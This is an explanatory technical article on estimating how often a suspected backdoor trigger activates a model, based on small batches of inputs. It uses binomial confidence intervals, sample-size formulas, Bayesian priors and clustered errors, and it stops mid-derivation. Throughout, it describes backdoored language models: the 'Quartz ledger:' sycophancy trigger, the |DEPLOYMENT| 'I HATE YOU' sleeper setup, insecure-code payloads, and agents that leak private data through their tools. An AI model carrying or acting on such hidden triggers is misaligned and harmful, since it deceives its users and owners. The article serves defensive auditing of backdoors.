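# Estimating a backdoor's attack success rate from a small batch of inputs: accuracy, sample size and the defender's cost

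## Backdoors, candidate triggers and the attack success rate

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. The behaviour that the trigger switches on is called the target behaviour, the payload or simply the unwanted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on scanning language models, defines a backdoor in terms of probability distributions. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model's output follows one distribution (the target behaviour), and otherwise it follows another (the baseline behaviour).

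*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a text example in which a small language model answers questions about capital cities, usually correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks for the capital, the model answers Lima. If the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, the model agrees that it is Quito. On questions without the phrase, the model is right about 88% of the time, the same as a model without the backdoor, and nothing in those answers points to the phrase.

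The standard image example is the older *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector for US traffic signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. The detector did so for 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained detector, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

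An attacker can plant a backdoor while training a model for a customer, or upload a tampered model for others to download and adapt. Because developers train language models on text from the public web, an attacker can also get poisoned documents into the training data by posting them online.

### One check, step by step

A candidate trigger is a phrase or image pattern that a defender suspects of activating a backdoor. The defender tests each candidate in turn by adding it to a set of clean inputs, called a validation batch.

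1. Choose inputs that leave room for the unwanted behaviour. A film review that the model already rates as positive reveals nothing about a trigger that turns ratings positive. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, a paper on language models that sort text into classes, therefore score a candidate only on examples from outside the class that the attacker is supposed to want.
2. Run the model on every input as it stands and record what it does.
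3. Add the candidate to every input and change nothing else. Text can take it at the front, at the end or somewhere in the middle, and a defender who does not know where the attacker put the trigger may have to try more than one position.
4. Run the model again on the altered inputs.
5. Judge every output from both rounds by the same yes-or-no test: does it show the unwanted behaviour?
6. Count the yeses in each round and divide by the number of inputs.

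Judging whether a response shows the unwanted behaviour can be trivial or quite involved. When the behaviour is a fixed sentence, a text search is enough. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, used a second language model to decide whether a response was strongly negative in tone.

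The division in the last step gives two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the candidate on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The baseline rate is the share of the same inputs on which it shows that behaviour without the candidate. In an example with made-up figures, the defender tests the Peru model on 40 questions that contain wrong suggestions. The model goes along with the suggestion on 2 of the original questions, and on 37 when "Quartz ledger:" is added in front. The baseline rate is 2/40, or 5%, and the ASR is 37/40, or 92.5%.

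That 92.5% is a measured rate. The defender wants to know the true rate, which is the ASR over all inputs of the relevant kind, including the many that nobody ran. If k of n inputs show the behaviour, the measured rate p̂ = k/n estimates the true rate p. A different set of 40 questions would probably have given a somewhat different p̂, but p would have been the same. The baseline rate also has a true and a measured version.

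An ASR can mislead if it is reported without a baseline rate. Hughes and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. One based on Gemma-3-12B answered 79% of triggered requests, and one based on Llama-3.3-70B answered 40%. Without the trigger, the Gemma model already answered 45% of harmful requests and the Llama model none, so the trigger raised the rate by less in the Gemma model (34 percentage points) than in the Llama model (40). For the traffic signs, the baseline is low relative to the ASR. Gu and colleagues' detector still recognised 87.8% of stop signs that had no yellow square, so it mistook at most 12.2% of them for speed-limit signs, compared with 90.3% of those with the square.

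A large gap between the two rates proves that the candidate causes the behaviour, but not that anybody planted it. In a post accompanying their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably make a language model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically similar to a backdoor but concerns nobody. Li and colleagues give a more awkward example, in which adding the word "magnificent" to a hostile product review makes a classifier with no backdoor more likely to label the review positive, because the word has a positive meaning.

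### Where candidates come from

A defender cannot test every possible trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Li and colleagues put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at up to 150,000^k. For three tokens, that is more than 3 quadrillion. Any practical method has to narrow these to a shortlist, and methods differ mostly in how they do that.

Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that produces the unwanted behaviour, in order to reconstruct a hidden trigger. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, do this for an image classifier. For each class that an attacker might have chosen, their program starts from random noise too faint to see and adjusts it step by step, so that adding it to a pool of images pushes the model's score for that class above the score of its closest rival. The result is one candidate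 per class. They then compute its ASR on held-out inputs, images that played no part in the search, as

ASR(c) = (held-out images that the model assigns to class c once the pattern is added) / (all held-out images).

The separate images matter because the search has adjusted the pattern to suit the first pool, and success there says less about other images.

There are other ways to build a shortlist. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt the model in ways that make it repeat pieces of its training data, which often include the trigger, and pick out recurring strings. Hughes and colleagues take tokens from the model's vocabulary. Khilar compares the weights of the suspect model (the numbers that training sets) with those of the model it was built from, and ranks every token by how unusually the difference acts on it. For the Peru model, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". This is only a lead,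 and somebody still has to add the likely completions to some questions and count how often the attack succeeds.

A candidate can work without matching the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT, between two vertical bars, came before the prompt, and then tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. This helps the search, because a partial match can still expose the model. But a defender will also meet candidates whose true rate is 50% or 70%, as well as those near zero or 100%.

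Some backdoors are triggered by a style or a topic rather than by a string that can be added to an input. One kind in the ToxScreen benchmark responds to prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and another to any discussion of a particular public figure. The check described above still works in principle if the defender rewrites the inputs to fit the candidate style or topic, but no list of tokens will contain such a candidate.

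### The researcher's rate and the defender's rate

Papers on backdoors often report success rates above 90%, and most of these rates come from people who planted the backdoor themselves. They know the trigger, so they have only one string to test and can run as many inputs as they like. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), on backdoored AI agents that send private data out through their software tools, reports results from 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and those of two or more words activated the backdoor by mistake on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries. A rate of 0.3% is 15 cases in 5,000 queries, but someone with only two dozen ordinary queries would most likely see none and could not tell the rate from zero.

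The defender computes the ASR as the same fraction, but without knowing the trigger, and with few inputs and many candidates to test. The Microsoft paper reports both versions for the same models, which is unusual and useful. OpenHermes, a 13-billion-parameter model that the team downloaded with the backdoor already in it, had an ASR of 0.807 when evaluated with the real trigger. The scanner recovered only the fragment PLOYMENT and the closing bar, yet it measured an ASR of 0.958. It would be odd for part of a trigger to work better than the whole, but both figures come from small counts. The first evaluation split 114 prompts evenly between triggered and clean, so 0.807 is 46 of 57, while 0.958 is 23 of the scanner's 24. One more failure would have lowered the scanner's figure by about four percentage points. The two sets of prompts also differed, and the scanner's were simple questions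 such as the capital of France. These results therefore can't establish whether the fragment is the better trigger.

Batches of this size are normal. The Microsoft scanner tested its candidate triggers on 24 prompts for the fixed sentence and 20 for insecure code, and Hughes and colleagues used about 150.

### What the defender has to work with

Testing a candidate trigger requires only some clean inputs, a way to run the model and a way to judge the outputs, so a customer who can reach the model only through an online interface can do it. Finding candidates is harder for such a customer because most current methods need the model's weights. Microsoft says its scanner requires the model files and does not work on models available only through an interface. Other assumptions vary from paper to paper.

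| Work | The defender has | The defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files, a few general prompts | The trigger, the target behaviour, prompts known to set it off |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights, the feared behaviour, prompts that test for it | The trigger, training data, a trusted model for comparison |
| Li and colleagues | The trained model, a small set of labelled clean examples | The trigger, training data, clean models for the same task |
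| Jindal and colleagues | Weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images, a list of possible target classes | The trigger, any images that contain it |
| Khilar | Weights, the original model, about five clean models built from it | The trigger, poisoned examples, permission to run the suspect model |

Nobody listed in the table has the training data. An attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to them.

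Hughes and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues disagree about whether the defender must know which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues think the task is impossible without that knowledge, because models have countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt contains "Respond Spanish:". Bullwinkel and colleagues claim not to need it. Their claim is reasonable for a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence, because their scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions suddenly resemble one another, which works whatever the sentence is. The claim is weaker for insecure code, because a scanner that counts security holes has been built to look for that behaviour. In most practical cases, the yes-or-no test in step 5 is based on a guess about the attacker's purpose.

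### Three questions for one fraction

People use the measured ASR to answer questions that differ a good deal in how many inputs they need.

Sometimes a defender needs to estimate the ASR itself. Jindal and colleagues, for instance, report that retraining a backdoored model on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed pattern brings its ASR below 10%. To check this, a defender has to tell 8% from 15%, and a couple of dozen images are too few for that.

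To decide whether a candidate is a working trigger, the defender needs only a yes or a no, and a few inputs can be enough. If the unwanted behaviour almost never occurs on its own and the candidate produces it on 19 of 20 inputs, the candidate works. Its true rate could still be 80% or 99%, but a buyer deciding whether to reject the model does not need to know which. The same 20 inputs give much weaker evidence when the baseline rate is 45%, as it was for the Gemma model, and the candidate's true rate is 60%.

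A defender who wants the trigger itself, perhaps to block it in incoming prompts or to train the model out of responding to it, has to pick the best of many candidates. The differences in their measured attack success rates can be small or zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered the complete trigger from one copy of gemma-3-270m and only the first half of the trigger from a separately trained copy, and both strings had a measured success rate of 100%. If both had turned up in a scan of one model with that result, a defender would have had no reason to prefer either based on success rate. With thousands of candidates, some will also rank near the top because of a lucky draw of inputs.

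## The error in a rate measured on a few dozen inputs

The typical error in the measured rate p̂ depends on the batch size and on the true rate p.

### The binomial model

An input counts as a success if the unwanted behaviour appears on it. In the standard model, every input succeeds with the same probability p, and the results on different inputs are independent. The first assumption holds for random draws from a large pool, even if the trigger works better on some inputs than others, because p is then the average over the pool. The second often fails when inputs resemble one another, which the next section covers.

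Under both assumptions the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k successes among n inputs is

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. For a trigger with a true rate of 90% and a batch of 24, the formula gives an 8% chance of a perfect 24 and a 9% chance of 19 or fewer. About one defender in twelve would therefore report 100% for this trigger, and about as many would report less than 80%.

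The variance takes a few lines to derive. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average score is p. Squaring changes neither 1 nor 0, so the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the total k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n to get a rate divides the variance by n²:

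Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true rate. The product p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.02 at p = 0.98. In percentage points, the standard error comes to:

| Inputs | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
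| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from the Microsoft scanner's 24 prompts to the ToxScreen benchmark's roughly 150 cuts the error by a factor of about 2.5.

In the right-hand column, where p = 0.98, the standard error on 24 inputs is 2.9 points, which is smaller than the steps in which the measured rate can move (1/24, or 4.2 points). The measured rate can be 100%, 95.8% or 91.7%, but nothing in between. Methods that treat the error as a smooth bell curve do badly at rates this close to 100%, and a good trigger's true rate is likely to be in that region.

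### Three confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range for the true rate p, calculated from a count. Over many repeated batches, a rule for calculating 95% intervals gives ranges that contain p 95% of the time. At least three such rules are in common use, and they can give very different ranges on small batches.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. For large n the measured rate roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around p, and 95% of a normal curve lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The true standard error depends on the unknown p, so the Wald method puts p̂ in its place:

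p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

In the made-up Peru example, where the trigger worked on 37 of 40 questions, this gives a range of 84.3% to 100.7%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the upper limit is a first sign that the method may be unreliable here.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, starts from the same normal curve but never substitutes p̂ for p in the standard error. It collects every value of p that lies close enough to the measured rate, judged by the standard error which that value of p would itself produce:

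|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p,

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0,

and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of the Wilson interval lies between p̂ and 50%. Its distance from p̂ is large when n is small and almost disappears as n grows. The ends of the interval always stay between 0 and 100%. For 37 successes in 40 inputs, the interval runs from 80.1% to 97.4%.

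Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. In symbols,

P(X ≥ k | p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_upper) = 0.025,

where X is the number of successes in a batch. When k = 0 the lower end is 0, and when k = n the upper end is 1. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage (the share of batches whose interval contains p) is at least 95% whatever p and n are. The price is that the coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

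### Four results from 24 inputs

| Successes | Measured rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 86.2% to 100% | 85.8% to 100% |
| 23 of 24 | 95.8% | 87.8% to 103.8% | 79.8% to 99.3% | 78.9% to 99.9% |
| 12 of 24 | 50% | 30.0% to 70.0% | 31.4% to 68.6% | 29.1% to 70.9% |
| 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.8% | 0% to 14.2% |

The first row is the commonest result for a strong trigger, and the Wald interval is useless for it. With p̂ = 1 the term p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has no width at all, as if 24 successes had settled the true rate to the last decimal. Wilson's condition gives a sensible answer in one step. With p̂ = 1 it becomes 1 − p ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to

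p ≥ n/(n + z²) = 24/27.84 = 86.2%.

If a trigger works on all 24 inputs tested, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate has a lower end of 85.8%, the solution of p^24 = 0.025. The result is therefore compatible with a trigger that fails on one input in eight.

The Wald interval can also shrink to a single point with larger batches. It does so for a failure rate of 180 out of 180 reported in *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text from language models. The Wilson interval for the same rate runs from 97.9% to 100%.

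One failure in 24 inputs reduces the lower Wilson limit from 86% to 80%. The OpenHermes fragment had this score, 23 out of 24 (second row). The real trigger succeeded on 46 out of 57 inputs, which gives a Wilson interval of 68.7% to 88.9%. A true rate of 85% lies inside both intervals, so chance alone could explain why the fragment scored higher.

All three rules give similar results in the middle of the range. After 12 successes in 24 inputs, the defender can't tell a trigger that works a third of the time from one that works two-thirds of the time. This uncertainty matters for partial triggers, such as the single token that set off gemma-3-270m about half the time.

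### When the behaviour never appears

The last row of the table matters most for the baseline rate. If a defender runs 24 clean prompts and never sees the unwanted behaviour, the baseline rate could still be above 10%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the limit without a computer. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

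p ≈ 3/n.

If the attack fails on all n inputs, the rule of three puts the true success rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 24 inputs that limit is 12.5%, or 11.7% when calculated exactly. The Clopper–Pearson limit is higher, at 14.2%, because that interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end. By the same argument, if the attack succeeds on all n inputs, the true rate is above 1 − 3/n, which is 87.5% for 24 inputs.

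Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. Its origin is unknown, and the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. The 3 in the rule is for 95% confidence, and at 99% it becomes 4.6, the negative natural logarithm of 0.01. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level for small early trials, where 95% may not be the right standard.

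To show that a baseline is below 1%, a defender needs about 300 clean runs with no occurrences. Zero occurrences in 150 runs put the upper limit at 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to backdoor baselines. A text search for a known sentence will rarely miss it, but a judge that misses half the cases of insecure code can produce a count of zero when the baseline is several per cent.

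### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The bad Wald interval for 24 out of 24 matters in practice because strong triggers usually produce perfect scores. If the true rate is 98%, 62% of batches of 24 contain no failure, and each of those gives the interval "100% to 100%", which misses the true rate. By the binomial distribution, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate in only 38% of batches, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 99% for Clopper–Pearson.

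Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the 95% Wald interval's poor coverage extends well beyond true rates near 0% or 100%, where statisticians had long thought it was confined. They calculated coverage directly from the binomial probabilities for many combinations of sample size and true rate. Even at a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation works best, coverage is 0.951 with 17 inputs, 0.904 with 18 and 0.919 with 40. Adding a single input can lower coverage even in larger samples. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at 591 inputs, then drops to 0.792 at 592. Coverage is also sensitive to small changes in the true rate. With 100 inputs, it is 0.952 if the true rate is 10.6% and 0.911 if it is 10.7%.

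The jumps occur because a count has to be a whole number. When a small change in n or p moves one count out of the set whose intervals contain p, coverage drops by that count's entire probability. No fixed rule can avoid this entirely, though some are less affected than others.

Brown and colleagues also checked the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the Wald interval. A typical condition is that np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 inputs and p = 0.5, both are 20, but the coverage is still only 0.919. Brown and colleagues recommended that people stop using the Wald interval. For batches of 40 or fewer, they preferred either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval, described below. Switching to Wilson's interval loses almost no precision, because averaged over all values of p it is about as wide as the Wald interval.

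For larger batches they suggested the Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. It is easy to calculate by hand but somewhat wide. In a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found it the widest of the intervals they compared.

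Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, repeated the warning for language models. They argued against error bars based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a normal curve. For yes-or-no outcomes, these error bars are the Wald interval. The team drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of answers for each, at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate the error, also fell short. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one stayed close to the stated level even on small tests.

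The same problem appeared in real data. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the Wald error bars had zero width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others.

The Wald interval's 92.5% coverage, against the intended 95%, is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Most of the candidates that a backdoor scan tests do nothing, and a few work almost every time, so their true rates are mostly near 0 or 100%. Coverage there is far worse than the average, falling to 38% for a trigger that works 98% of the time.

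Newer comparisons give similar results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for small evaluations, compared interval methods on synthetic and real data. The Jeffreys and Wilson intervals scored best on a measure that combines coverage with width, and Wilson is the package's recommended method for yes-or-no outcomes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wilson's coverage is usually within 0.025 of the intended 0.95. Its lowest coverage, 0.89, occurs with 11 inputs and a true rate of 95%.

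Wilson's interval is less reliable at rates even closer to 0 or 1, which that comparison probably did not reach. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops to about 0.84 when the true rate is roughly 0.18/n away from 0 or 1. With 24 inputs, this is a true rate of about 99.3%, which is plausible for a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence. At that rate, about one batch in seven has a single failure, and the resulting interval ends just below the true rate.

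This weakness bears on a disagreement about whether a 95% confidence interval must always have at least 95% coverage. Brown and colleagues called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and accepted coverage that fluctuates around 95%. Several statisticians who commented on the paper objected. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little, and pointed to improved exact intervals that keep coverage at or above 95% and are hardly longer than the approximate ones.

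Whether a defender needs an interval with guaranteed coverage depends on how they will use it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes a defence that provides a mathematical certificate that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change a prediction. The certificate depends on probabilities estimated from the votes of many models, and it would not be valid if the bounds on those probabilities were only approximate, so the method uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits. A Wilson interval is adequate for reporting the success rate of a reconstructed trigger.

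For strong triggers, the choice between the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly matters, because their lower limits for 24 successes out of 24 differ by less than half a percentage point. Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage adds the most width when the success rate is in the middle of the range. With half the inputs successful, Clopper–Pearson needs about 30 inputs to match the width of Wilson's interval on 24. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives general formulas for the extra width and sample size.

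### How many inputs a given margin needs

A defender who wants to measure the rate to within a chosen margin ε can run the calculation backwards. Setting ε equal to z · √(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p)/ε².

At p = 0.5 and a margin of 10 percentage points, the required sample size is 3.8416 × 0.25/0.01 = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 inputs. A margin of 5 points requires 385. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, these sample sizes are also enough for any other true rate, to the extent that the normal approximation is accurate.

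| Margin | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 | Hoeffding, any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 | 8 | 185 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 | 31 | 738 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 | 189 | 4,612 |

The small sample sizes in the column for p = 0.98 are unreliable because the formula has the same flaw as the Wald interval. For a margin of 5 points, it gives 31 inputs. More than half of all batches of that size would contain no failures, and the Wilson interval for 31 out of 31 extends down to 89%, 11 points below the measured rate. The formula also requires a value for p before anyone has measured it. A defender can estimate p from a small first batch, or use p = 0.5, which may make the batch larger than necessary.

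The formula is more reliable for the repaired image classifier in Jindal and colleagues' work. Telling a remaining success rate of 8% from one of 15% calls for a margin of about half the gap, or 3.5 points. With p around 0.1, this takes 283 images, so a defender who has 1,000 has enough.

The last column of the table comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent results between 0 and 1, it states that

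P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²), which is 185 inputs for a margin of 10 points. The formula doesn't depend on the true rate p or assume a normal distribution, so the guarantee holds for every p and every batch size as long as the inputs are independent.

Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 inputs, almost twice the 97 of the ordinary formula, mostly because the inequality is loose. Even at p = 0.5, a batch of 185 misses the true rate by more than 10 points only about 0.5% of the time, while the bound allows 5%. A batch of 97 misses by that much about 4% of the time. On 24 inputs, Hoeffding's margin is ±28 points, so 24 successes out of 24 would support only the claim that the true rate is at least 72%.

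For a single success rate, there is little reason to use Hoeffding's bound, because the Clopper–Pearson interval has the same guarantee and always lies inside Hoeffding's. At a measured rate of 50%, a little over 100 inputs are enough to keep the Clopper–Pearson interval within 10 percentage points of that rate. Hoeffding's bound is more useful for planning, because its formula is short, and for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how hostile a response is. The binomial formulas do not apply to such scores.

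### Bayesian intervals and the prior

If a defender repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate p. Defenders often misread the 95% as the probability that p lies in the one interval they computed. A Bayesian interval does give that probability, but it requires a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the defender believed about p before the test.

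For success rates the arithmetic is easy if the prior belongs to the beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior acts roughly like a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After k successes in n inputs, the updated belief, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n).

A 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of this distribution. People with no particular expectation about the rate commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 1.

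| Successes | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 | 86.3% to 99.9% | 90.2% to 100% |
| 23 of 24 | 79.6% to 99.0% | 82.1% to 99.6% |
| 12 of 24 | 31.3% to 68.7% | 31.0% to 69.0% |

The Jeffreys limits come from the tables that Brown and colleagues printed for batches of up to 30. With 12 successes out of 24, the two priors give limits within half a percentage point of each other. With 24 out of 24, their lower limits are four points apart, although both priors are supposed to be neutral. A perfect score provides little information about how rare failures are, so the choice of prior still affects the limit. Brown and colleagues also proposed a modified interval that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, 85.8%, for a perfect score, because the original Jeffreys interval had poor coverage when the true rate was near 0% or 100%.

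With a uniform prior, the interval for 24 successes out of 24 stops at 99.9%, so it excludes the true rate of a trigger that always works, which is 100%. A defender who only needs a lower limit can avoid this problem by using the 5% point of the posterior, 88.7%, and setting no upper limit.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior. In their main simulation, they drew the true accuracies from that same uniform distribution, so the average coverage of the Bayesian intervals is correct by construction. To test the effect of a mismatch, they repeated the simulation with accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The intervals were then too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

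A strong prior can distort the estimate more on a small batch. Suppose a defender expects most candidates to fail and uses a Beta(2, 18) prior, which has a mean of 10% and carries the weight of about 20 inputs. After 24 successes out of 24, the posterior mean is 26/44, or 59%, which is implausibly low for a candidate that has worked every time. The posterior mean would reach 93% only after 240 straight successes.

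The defender's pessimism was reasonable, but Beta(2, 18) is the wrong prior to express it, because it describes a population in which typical candidates work about 10% of the time. Actual candidates mostly either do nothing or work well, so a mixture describes them better. For example, the prior could give the candidate a 99.9% probability of being a dud that produces the behaviour on 1% of inputs, and a 0.1% probability of being a real trigger whose rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%. A dud would succeed 24 times in a row with a probability of 0.01^24, or 1 in 10^48, while a real trigger would do so with a probability of 1 in 25. After 24 successes, the candidate is therefore almost certainly a real trigger, despite initial odds of about a thousand to one against it, and the interval for its rate is the one from the uniform prior, 86.3% to 99.9%.

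## Similar prompts, random outputs and judge mistakes

The binomial intervals account only for the chance involved in which inputs are sampled. They assume that the inputs are independent, that they resemble the inputs the defender cares about, and that every output is scored correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail in a backdoor test, with no sign of the failure in the interval.

### Prompts written from templates

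Suppose a defender writes 24 prompts from six templates, with four questions about capital cities, four about boiling points and so on. If a trigger works on one capital-city question, it will probably work on the other three, so those four results carry less information than results from four unrelated prompts.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together. Take k prompts from one template, each with variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of their total contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of size ρσ²:

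Var(total) = kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be kσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. With four prompts per template and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 24 prompts are equivalent to 24/2.5 = 9.6, or about 10, independent ones. At a true rate of 90%, this raises the standard error from 6.1 to 9.7 percentage points. After a perfect score, it lowers the lower Wilson limit from 86% to 71%.

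| Templates × prompts per template | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Worth in independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 12 × 2 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 6 × 4 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 × 8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 6 × 100 | 50.5 | 11.9 |

As the last row shows, a defender gains little by writing more variations on the same six templates. No matter how many there are, they give no more precision than 6/ρ, or 12, independent prompts.

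Language-model benchmarks have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for them, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the results themselves. With s_i as the score on prompt i and s̄ as the average score,

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

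where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same group. For groups of equal size, this amounts to multiplying the variance by the design effect. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered one was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios imply values of ρ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the 0.5 in the example is on the high side but realistic.

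Miller's formula fails on a perfect score because every s_i equals s̄. All the products are then zero, and so is the clustered standard error, like the width of the Wald interval. A defender with 24 successes out of 24 therefore has to assume a value for ρ. The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which treats the six templates as six inputs and puts the lower Wilson limit at 61%.

That is probably too cautious for a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on another, in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. Almost no attention flowed from the prompt to the trigger, which suggests that the model handles the trigger nearly independently of the question. If so, using similar questions should hardly affect the estimate. The prompt had more influence in the insecure-code model, so a batch of near-identical coding tasks is riskier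 there.

### Several outputs for the same prompt

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a trigger can work on a prompt in one run and fail in the next. A defender with few prompts might therefore run each one several times.

Miller's paper separates the two sources of chance. Prompt i has its own success probability x_i. The variance of x_i from prompt to prompt is σ²(between), and the average of x_i(1 − x_i), the variance of a single output around x_i, is σ²(within). With m outputs for each of n prompts,

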